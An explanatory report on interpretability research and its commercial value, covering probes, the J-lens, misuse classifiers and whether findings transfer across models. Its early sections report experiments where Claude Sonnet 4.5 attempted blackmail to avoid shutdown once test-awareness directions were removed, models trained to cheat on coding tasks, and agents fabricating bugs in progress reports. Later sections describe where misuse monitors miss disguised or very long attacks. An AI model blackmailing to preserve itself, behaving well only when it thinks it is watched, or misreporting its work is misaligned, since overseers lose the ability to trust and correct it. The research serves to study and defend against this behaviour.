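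A controlled experiment on test awareness cast Sonnet 4.5 as an email assistant that finds evidence of an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down that day. Earlier Claude models sometimes responded with blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 did not. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, so the researchers tested whether the model behaved well partly because its activations marked the scenario as a test. They chose 28 words and word fragments, such as "fictional", "benchmark" and "simul", and removed the corresponding directions from the activations at every token position, in the layers where the lens works best. They ran six prompts 30 times each, with and without this change.

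| | Unmodified model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning states that the scenario is a test** | 71% | 3% |
| **Model attempts blackmail** | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

So the directions had contributed to the model's good behaviour but didn't account for all of it. The model still declined in the large majority of runs, reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. All six prompts belong to one contrived scenario, so the 7% figure doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Anthropic learned that a perfect score on its test had made the model look safer than it was. An outsider with API access might have suspected this from the model's remarks about being tested, but couldn't have run the second half of the experiment.

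An audit can also look for goals that the model picked up in training. The researchers tested whether the J-lens could find such goals in models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to misbehave, including one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, they made the cheating model begin its response with "I" and read the lens at that word. Terms such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared often, but almost never in a comparison model without that training. The terms also appeared at an earlier checkpoint, after the model had trained on documents describing the cheats but before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to use them. A developer that screened its checkpoints this way might catch a problem early, but in this test the researchers knew roughly which words to count, and prompts unrelated to coding gave no signal.

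Anthropic's second tool for the same purpose, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in ordinary text and then tries to rebuild the activation from the description. It can express relationships that a list of single words can't, but it takes much more compute than the J-lens and may describe things that aren't in the activation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports cases involving Opus 4.6 and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which signs of deception appeared in the activations but not in the written reasoning. It also reports that Anthropic plans to make the technique a standard part of audits before release. If written reasoning keeps becoming less useful as evidence, developers will need a tool of this kind to understand the models they sell.

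### Correcting training

The J-lens experiments suggested that a model's unwritten reasoning uses the same representations as what it might later write. If that is right, training a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it to ask about its principles should also change what it does when nobody asks. The researchers tested this prediction on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a technique they call *counterfactual reflection training*.

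Anthropic researchers took 10,000 task prompts from the company's production training environments, let the model work on each one and cut the transcript off at a random turn. Then they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good answer, they showed the model principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. They then removed the principles from the transcript and trained the model to give the same answer without them. They did not train it on its conduct in the task itself.

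The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, they used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and fabricated one, and asked the model for a progress report. On a scale where 0 means open admission and 1 means presenting the fabrication as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-play scenarios with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, a similar score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score on the first test rose back to 0.22, so most of that improvement depended on the concepts the training had instilled. A similar removal reversed less of the gain on the second test.

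An AI grader assigned the scores, and two honesty tests don't measure how the technique would affect everything else a product has to do. If it works as well as it seems to, Anthropic would have a better model because it studied the internals of its existing ones, which is the kind of benefit a developer hopes for. But Anthropic wouldn't have much of a secret, because a competitor that read the paper would mainly have to supply its own tasks and principles. Studying activations suggested the technique and helped explain why it worked, but applying it takes only text examples and the ability to fine-tune a model.

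### Monitoring in production

The clearest financial return so far comes from detecting misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's earlier approach, in which separate language models, called classifiers, screen conversations and block dangerous ones. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on ordinary conversations by 0.38%. A company that serves a model to millions of people would like to reduce both.

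A probe takes less computation than a separate model because it uses activations the main model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the token through a separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

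Anthropic's probe works much like the truth probe, except that it reads all the layers at once and scores a response while the model is still writing it. Its training labels describe whole conversations, but a dangerous answer may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag those too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight to the tokens that the probe rates most likely to be harmful. They also average the score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word doesn't cause a response to be flagged.

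A probe fitted to Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a very small separate classifier and almost as well as a larger one that Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone, apparently because they made different mistakes.

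The production version, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses both. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and a weighted average of their two scores decides those cases. Anthropic ran it for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, processing real traffic without affecting users, and it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It used 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

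Only part of this saving came from interpretability. Before adding a probe, Anthropic had already cut the cost to 27.8% of the previous generation's, mainly by making the classifiers more efficient and using a small classifier to choose which exchanges to send to a larger one. The probe then cut the remaining cost by a factor of eight. Security does not appear to have suffered. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production version, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system, though one vulnerability is too few to establish a precise rate.

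Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probes fitted to Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini models prompted to act as classifiers. The paper's overall error rate counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all requests are harmless.

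| Monitor | Overall error | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed attacks disguised in a narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Google's selected probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71% | 55.41% | 41.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.42% | 33.87% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short malicious request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the result. The selected probe instead uses the score of the most suspicious stretch of ten tokens. It is nearly as accurate overall as the larger Gemini models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining the probe with Flash, and sending Flash only the doubtful cases, can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide and often overlap.

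Google has put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. The selected probe missed about twice as many of the disguised attacks as Gemini Flash did, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Cyberattacks are hard for any monitor to catch because a request to find a software flaw may come from the person who has to repair it. A developer that can tell attackers from defenders more reliably can sell a more capable model to security teams and turn fewer of them away. Anthropic added six probes for cyber misuse when it released Opus 4.6, according to Cyber Security News. Fortune (2026) reports that the probes monitor the model's internal activity as it generates responses.

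Only the developer can benefit in this way, because only it has access to the model's internals. A business that uses Claude through the API can add its own text classifier but not a probe, even though both companies have largely published their methods.

### Selling explanations to customers

Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a more direct way for a developer to make money from studying its model. It gives the example of mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions and so prevents them from using a model that nobody can explain. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations.

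Amodei had a different emphasis at a public event early that year, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said that interpretability had no commercial value for at least the first four years that Anthropic worked on it, and that such value was only beginning to appear "in the distance". He said Anthropic had kept a team on it despite fierce competition because understanding models is "a public good that benefits everyone", and had published all of the work so that others could benefit.

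The two statements are compatible, since the remark at the Council was mostly about the past and the essay announced a plan. Both also suited the occasion. At the Council, the moderator had raised the cynical view that Anthropic's talk of its mission was just marketing, and a research programme that earned nothing was a good counterexample. In the essay, Amodei was urging Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability, and he warned that Anthropic could otherwise gain the advantage. Because he meant the warning to spur rivals, it is weak evidence that the advantage exists. It is also hard to see how a company that publishes all of its interpretability research could gain a lasting *unique* advantage from it, unless it keeps something else back, such as the tools fitted to its own models.

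Explaining a mortgage decision is also harder than finding suspicious words in an audit. An applicant wants to know which facts led to the refusal, and a J-lens readout only lists words that the activations might lead the model to write. Attribution graphs come closer to an explanation because they trace how internal features combine to produce a particular output. But Amodei wrote in the same essay that Anthropic had found only a small number of these circuits, through a manual process. The lender would also have to trust the explanation. A competitor with an open-weight model could let the lender repeat the analysis itself, so closed weights might be a handicap in this market.

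Better interpretability could still win customers without explaining individual decisions. Amodei argued that companies avoid using AI for some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can put firm limits on its errors, and that understanding a model's internals could help set them. He added that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups, which might let it profit from methods that other companies use. Both ideas were further from producing income than a probe that cuts computing costs as soon as it is deployed.

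### How long the value lasts

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the model was due to leave ChatGPT that October. A probe fitted to GPT-5.5 would have been useful in ChatGPT for about six months. It would keep some value for as long as OpenAI served the model elsewhere, but it is tied to that model's weights and would not carry over to a successor with new ones.

Developers have to refit their interpretability tools for each new model. Cunningham and colleagues used the activations of Sonnet 4 for their research probe and those of Sonnet 4.5 for the production version. Developers also have to check the threshold that triggers an alarm and the formula that combines the probe's score with the classifier's. The J-lens needs a new table J_ℓ for each layer of a new model. The researchers could keep their list of 28 test-related words, adjusting it if the vocabulary changed, but would have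 to recompute the directions.

Sparse autoencoders lose the most value when a developer moves to a new model. These networks are trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of features, many of which people can label. Anthropic used them to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, with another AI system helping to work out what the features meant. Training a sparse autoencoder is expensive, and each new model needs a new one, whose features must then be labelled.

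Other artifacts take little data or computation to replace. The J-lens needs only 1,000 prompts and no labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of their data and found that more didn't help. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the best, which suggests that training one probe costs little. The exception was training on very long prompts, which cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The probe they selected learns from short prompts and still works on long ones, so Google can avoid that expense each time it fits the same design to a new model.

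Testing a probe may well take more work than fitting it. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system for Sonnet 4.5, and a new probe on a new model may have different weaknesses. Text classifiers have an advantage here because they don't read the activations of the model they guard. Anthropic used classifiers fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 to protect Opus 4 in one experiment and Sonnet 4.5 in production. A developer that relies on probes does extra work at every release in return for lower costs between releases.

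A developer can reuse its methods, and much of the material that goes into them, when it changes models. The labelled conversations and the collection of past attacks are text, so the developer can run them through any model it builds. It can also reuse the design of the probe and the software that runs it inside a live service. In earlier work on "sleeper agents", models trained to hide dangerous behaviour until a trigger appears, Anthropic made probes from pairs of short dialogues. In each pair, someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and it answers yes in one version and no in the other. The same pairs produced accurate probes in several base models.

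Some findings about one model are more likely than others to hold for its successor. The J-lens researchers confirmed their key results in Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as well as Sonnet 4.5, so the general organisation they describe has a fair chance of appearing in the next Claude model. The 7% blackmail rate applies only to Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic would have to repeat the experiment to learn whether a successor's good behaviour also depends on signs that it is being tested.

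## How similar are the internals of different models?

A discovery about one developer's model helps a competitor only if the competitor's model works in a similar way. If all large language models develop the same internal parts, a finding about Claude also applies to Llama, and anyone can make it by studying Llama, whose weights are public. But the finding is of little use to people who can't examine Claude if each model is different inside.

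Universality is the idea that different models develop similar features and mechanisms. In its strong form, all sufficiently capable models converge on the same basic parts, whatever their design or training data. In its weak form, models with similar data and tasks develop similar features, though the details may differ. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) quotes a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues on how universality would affect research. If the strong form held, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and look for its entries in every new model. If universality were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one by one and hope those models didn't change every year. Most of the evidence gathered since the 2020 essay fits the weak form.

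### The same geometry in different coordinates

Two models can store the same concepts in the same arrangement and still have very different activations. A model's activations are a list of numbers, and because training starts from random weights, nothing makes the 500th number in one model's list correspond to the 500th number in another's. The lists may also have different lengths.

Suppose three tiny models each represent "cat", "dog" and "car" as vectors of two numbers. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

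| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| **dog** | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| **car** | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| **Cosine, cat and dog** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Cosine, dog and car** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Cosine, cat and car** | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

B is A after a quarter turn, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), so the cosine between any two words is the same in both models. Compared directly, the models seem to have nothing in common, because each word's vector in A is at a right angle to its vector in B. A probe that detects cars in A would detect cats in B, because B's "cat" has the coordinates of A's "car". Someone who knew only the vectors for "cat" and "dog" in both models could work out the turn and apply it to A's "car" to get (−1, 0), its coordinates in B.

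Researchers therefore usually compare the relations within each model. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from a table of similarities between every pair of items in one model, K, and the same table for the other model, L. After centring both tables, it computes

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional, as they are for A and B. Another index, mutual k-nearest neighbours, counts how many of each item's k closest neighbours are the same in both models, regardless of how close they are. With k = 1, model C matches A perfectly, because in both models the closest word to "cat" is "dog", the closest to "dog" is "cat", and the closest to "car" is "dog". CKA gives A and C a lower score because the cosines differ, so whether they count as similar depends on the index.

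A second approach fits a map from one model's activations to the other's. Researchers compare an orthogonal Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect the space, with an unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and skew it. If the orthogonal map does almost as well as the unrestricted one on words not used in the fitting, the two models have nearly the same geometry.

Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder on each model and look for matching features, or compare circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular step. Both methods give more specific results than a similarity index, which reduces the comparison of two whole models to one number. But features from different models don't share coordinates, and two circuits can be "the same" in several senses.

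### The Platonic representation hypothesis and its critics

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model trained on images and a model trained on text should end up arranging concepts in similar ways, because images and text describe the same world. When they compared vision models with language models, they found that better language models were more similar to the vision models.

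Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the way the scores are calculated could explain much of this trend. Larger models have more activations per example, and when there are many activations and few examples, some will correlate by chance. For two unrelated sets of standardised activations with d₁ and d₂ numbers per example, the expected sum of squared covariances over n examples is d₁d₂/(n − 1). The chance score for CKA therefore grows roughly with the ratio of model width to number of examples, which was as high as 8 in the comparisons they repeated. Nearest-neighbour scores are much less affected. With 1,024 examples and k = 10, the expected score by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the model is.

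Depth also inflates the score. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 32-layer models have 1,024, so the deeper models are more likely to have a pair that matches well by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that each image went with the wrong text, repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers, and did this many times. They then took τ, the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and rescaled the real score s:

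calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

If shuffled data reach a τ of 0.30, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14. If they reach 0.45, the same raw score becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the calibrated scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed at about 0.85. More capable models matched more closely in which items are near each other, but not in how far apart the items are, as with models A and C in the example. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. They regard it as a refinement, since two models with the same full geometry must also have the same neighbours.

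Part of the disagreement is about what counts as convergence. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the possible criteria by strength. They observe that under the Platonic hypothesis, models agree in the strongest sense, but the evidence for it is overlapping neighbours, which meets one of the weaker criteria. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that larger models have more room for accidental correlations, so a high score doesn't establish that two models represent the same thing. It adds that a better version of the hypothesis may have to account for what a representation does in a task.

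### A comparison of J-lens vectors

In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow of University College London compared models by how their activations affect what they write. Their paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, uses Anthropic's J-lens, which gives every word a vector at each layer. The vector is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to write that word, immediately or later. It is v = J_ℓᵀu, where J_ℓ is the lens's matrix for layer ℓ and u is the word's row in the model's unembedding matrix, W_U.

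The full study covers 45 open-weight models. For its main comparison, Murphy and Brostow used 23 language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3), with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated vectors for 1,456 English words and made a table of the cosines between the vectors. They then compared the tables across 207 pairs of models from different families, using a version of CKA that averages zero for unrelated tables.

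| What they compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors at the first layer | 0.50 |
| J-lens vectors 87% of the way through the model | 0.78 |
| The same late vectors, without what word co-occurrence statistics can predict | 0.72 |
| The vocabulary tables alone, without any layers | 0.64 |
| Trained vocabulary tables with untrained layers (ten models) | 0.57 |
| J-lens vectors with the words shuffled | 0.002 |

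Much of the agreement is already present in the vocabulary tables, which encode, for example, that "dog" and "puppy" are related. The trained layers increase it. The comparison avoids the main problems that Gröger and colleagues identified, because its index corrects for chance and it uses layers at fixed depths instead of searching for the best pair. A nearest-neighbour measure gave similar results. The result doesn't contradict their finding about global geometry, since they compared language models with vision models, while these are all language models that learned from text.

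The models' geometries were similar enough that a rotation could map much of one onto another. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. When they used the transferred vectors for steering, rotations between language models achieved 92% of what the best linear map did.

It isn't obvious why a rotation works so well, because training alone would allow one model to have a stretched version of another's geometry, as long as its later layers compensated. But these models rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer processes it. Murphy and Brostow prove that this fixes the angles within a single model, but their proof doesn't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles. They conjecture that the models have learned the same relations among concepts, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, but leave this for others to test.

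Murphy and Brostow's results for vision models count against strong universality. The arrangement of class names in 19 image classifiers trained without text agreed with that in all 23 language models well above chance. However, vision models trained on unlabelled images showed no such agreement in their J-lens vectors, and scored lower on a nearest-neighbour measure (0.140) than versions with random layers (0.174), although their ordinary activations did align with those of other models. Murphy and Brostow conclude that the similarity in J-lens vectors seems to require training that ends in words or other meaningful categories, so a model's training task apparently matters as well as the world it learns about.

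### Different features from the same model

Researchers once hoped that sparse autoencoders would reveal the true list of features a model uses. If they do, two autoencoders trained on the same model should produce the same list.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open research model. Each had 32,768 features, and both were trained on the same text in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values of an autoencoder's weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the part of the autoencoder that detects each feature and once using the part that writes it back. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine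 similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. For example, one autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the feature paired with it in another autoencoder responded to fragments of longer, often non-English words.

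How many features overlap depends on how researchers build and train the autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work found more than 90% of features shared in GPT-2, but with smaller autoencoders of an older design. In their own tests, the older design and longer training gave more overlap, while larger autoencoders gave less.

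A follow-up suggests that the missing features matter less than one would expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though under a looser matching rule than Paulo and Belrose used. Most features turned up either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and were more likely to respond to bits of spelling or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

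Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. Each autoencoder seems to divide that region along different axes, so individual features don't match from one run to the next.

Seed dependence therefore mostly reflects the autoencoder, since the model underneath is identical. If two autoencoders trained on Llama share only 30% of their features, a small overlap between a Llama autoencoder and a Qwen autoencoder wouldn't prove that Llama and Qwen differ much. A developer's list of features also depends partly on the training run that produced it. The features Anthropic extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, are one useful way of dividing up that model's activations, and a second run might well have produced a partly different list.

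### Comparing Llama and Qwen with a crosscoder

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one set of features for two models from their activations on the same text. A shared feature has a single level of activity but two directions, one in each model, so the models' coordinates don't have to agree. Researchers had mostly used crosscoders to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to apply one to models with different architectures, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

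An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss differences between models, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces its error more than a feature that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for Llama and some for Qwen, and prevented them from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. They trained this version, which had 131,072 features, on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers. They decided in advance to make 5% of the features exclusive, so that figure doesn't mean that the two models are 95% alike.

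The exclusive features they found in Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and narrower ones for subjects such as the status of Taiwan. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. To check that these features were exclusive, they fitted a separate linear map between the models, carried each feature across and compared its effects on the two models' answers. All of them received the highest possible score for exclusivity.

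In a second comparison, researchers paired OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, which they hadn't known to look for, and a Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek result is weaker confirmation than the same result in an unrelated model would be, because DeepSeek made this model by training a Qwen3-8B model further.

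The features a crosscoder finds depend partly on the random seed. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama–Qwen version three times, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. They say that most of the features labelled exclusive don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend using the method to find candidates that researchers then test in other ways. An exclusive feature is only a difference in how the models represent something, so Llama can still discuss the Communist Party's positions without having a single direction like Qwen's.

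### Which properties of a finding carry over

A finding about one model can hold in a second model in some respects but not others. Trott distinguishes five such respects, using attention heads as his main example. Attention heads are parts of a layer that determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens. Induction heads, for instance, help a model continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that followed it.

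| Respect | What it would mean for induction heads |
|---|---|
| **Function** | Different models have heads that continue repeated sequences |
| **Development** | The heads appear at a similar point in training |
| **Position** | They are at a similar depth in the model |
| **Relations** | They work with similar partners, such as a head that tracks the preceding token |
| **Configuration** | They occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights or activations |

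Induction heads do well on the first four. Trott thinks this is partly because they are so useful for predicting the next token, the task that all language models are trained on. A mechanism that helps with a task all these models share is more likely to be universal than one that researchers defined from a human concept.

Trott tested how and where an even simpler kind of head develops, one that attends to the token immediately before the current one. He used four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each size that differed only in their random seeds. In nearly all of them, strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Its growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The head's location was less predictable. In the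 smallest model, it formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, and its location showed little consistency across sizes. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attended to, not how they affected the model's predictions.

Location varies even more between the two code models in *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. The paper compares them on 58 programming concepts in Python and 57 in Rust. To study the "for" loop, Wilam wrote many prompts that contained one and recorded which neurons (individual units in a layer) were active in all of them. He then removed the neurons that were also active when the word "for" appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. The fraction that remained measures how much of the circuit is specific to the concept and not just to the word.

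The same concepts tended to have the most specific circuits in Qwen and DeepSeek, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But these circuits were clearest at layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Within each model, the depth was similar for both languages, so the difference seems to come from the models themselves. For six Python keywords, including "import" and "break", Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

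The layer numbers should be read with caution because Wilam counted a neuron as active only if its value passed a fixed threshold, which missed weaker signals. Linear probes could distinguish the Python concepts from the bare words with more than 97% accuracy at every layer of Qwen, so the information is present well outside the layers where the circuits are clearest. He tested the causal role of the circuits only for Python in Qwen, where four of the seven concepts he reports passed clearly. With only two models, we can't tell whether architecture, training data or chance caused the difference.

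Attention heads with the same function may work in a wider range of contexts in one model than in another. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found heads that help interpret ambiguous words in Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. For example, the clue "marinated" before "lamb" indicates meat, while "friendly" indicates an animal. When the researchers separated the clue from the ambiguous word or changed the clue's part of speech, the heads in the smaller model often stopped attending to the clue, while several in the larger model still did.

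If one developer finds a truth direction in its model, for example, this evidence suggests that another developer would have good reason to look for one in its own model, but little reason to expect it at the same layer. The vector itself would also be in different coordinates. The second developer would save the time it takes to come up with the idea but would still have to do the measurements.

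### What open models can tell us about closed ones

Nearly all of these comparisons use open-weight models, because researchers need activations from both models. Even Jiralerspong and Bricken, who had ties to Anthropic, published a comparison of open models only. Evidence about the internals of closed models usually covers a single developer's family of models. Anthropic's J-lens results, for example, cover three Claude models, which may share data and design choices that other companies' models don't.

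Trott points out that the models researchers can study aren't a representative sample of possible models, since commercial and research interests determine which ones exist. Extending the findings to closed models therefore requires a reason to think the two groups are alike, and there are fairly good ones. The leading closed language models also learn to predict text, and much of it is probably similar to the text the studied models learn from. If weak universality is right, the closed models should have many of the same features.

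In Murphy and Brostow's comparison, agreement between model families rose with size up to about a billion parameters, then levelled off up to 32 billion, the largest size tested. There was no sign that larger models become less similar, but the most capable closed models may be much larger than 32 billion parameters. The main tests also used base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, whereas companies train their products extensively after that stage to follow instructions, refuse certain requests and adopt a particular character.

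Most of the differences the crosscoder found were of a kind that this later training can produce, such as the copyright refusals and a feature that makes GPT-OSS-20B identify itself as ChatGPT, although the study didn't trace where they came from. So an outsider can be fairly confident that a closed model relates common concepts to each other much as open models do, and that it has something like induction heads. They can be much less confident about the depth at which it handles a given concept, and least confident about how it represents its developer's own rules and policies. OpenAI's closed models may have a copyright feature like the one in GPT-OSS-20B, but people outside the company can't look for it.

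A developer could let outsiders check part of this without releasing its weights. CKA needs only the similarities between pairs of words, so for Murphy and Brostow's 1,456 words, about a million cosines from Claude would be enough to compare it with any open model. Anthropic can make the comparison without publishing anything, because it has Claude and can download Llama. It can therefore find out which public findings apply to Claude, while its competitors have to infer which of Anthropic's findings apply to their own models or repeat the work.

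## Does a tool built inside one model work in another?

If two models arrange their concepts in similar ways, a probe or direction from one should work in the other after a translation between their coordinates. Researchers can test this by building a tool in one model (the source), translating it into the coordinates of another (the target) and checking whether it still works. Several groups ran such tests on open-weight models in 2026. In the largest test, tools from one model often worked about as well as tools built in the target. In another test, random vectors produced much of the tool's apparent effect.

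### Translating a direction

The translation starts with text that needs no labels. Researchers run the same prompts through both models and record the activations at one layer of each, usually over the last token. Every prompt then gives a pair of lists, one from each model. From these pairs they fit a map:

M(x) = (x − μ_X)W + μ_Y

Here x is the source's list for some prompt, μ_X and μ_Y are the two models' average lists, and W is a table of numbers that converts one model's coordinates into the other's. Ridge regression chooses the W that minimises

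‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where X and Y contain the paired lists, one row per prompt, with the averages subtracted. The first term is the map's squared error. The second penalises large entries in W, and λ sets how heavily. Between two models with 4,096 numbers per list, W has almost 17 million entries, so without a penalty it could fit a few thousand prompts by memorising accidents.

A direction δ is a difference between two averages, so μ_X and μ_Y cancel out and the translated direction is δW. For example, the tiny model B is the tiny model A after a quarter turn that sends (x, y) to (−y, x). In A, the direction from "cat" at (1, 0) to "car" at (0, 1) is (−1, 1). A map that has learned the turn converts this to (−1, −1), which matches the direction in B from "cat" at (0, 1) to "car" at (−1, 0).

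Real maps are less exact, so researchers compare the carried tool with one built in the target from labelled examples. The share of the target's own effect that the carried tool reproduces is its recovery:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

Recovery is (E_carried − E₀)/(E_native − E₀), where E₀ is the result with no tool, E_native is the result with the target model's own tool, and E_carried is the result with the imported tool. For example, Qwen2.5-72B answers 58% of a set of science questions correctly with no tool and 93% with its own direction. If an imported direction raised the score to 79%, recovery would be 21/35, or 60%. If it lowered the score below 58%, recovery would be negative.

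The comparison also needs random controls, because a large enough push in any direction can change what a model writes. A direction taken from another model has to do clearly better than a random vector of the same length.

### Eleven models and 110 pairs

In the largest test so far, *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred tools from each of 11 open-weight models to the other ten, for 110 ordered pairs. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

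One of their tools, the correctness direction, picks answers to multiple-choice questions. To build it, they took 50 questions with known answers, subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the right one for each question, and averaged the differences. They scored each answer to a new question by how far its activations lay along this direction. They tested it on ARC, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

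They also transferred a refusal direction and a probe for whether a film review is positive to another model. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations should make the model refuse even harmless requests, so they counted how often it did.

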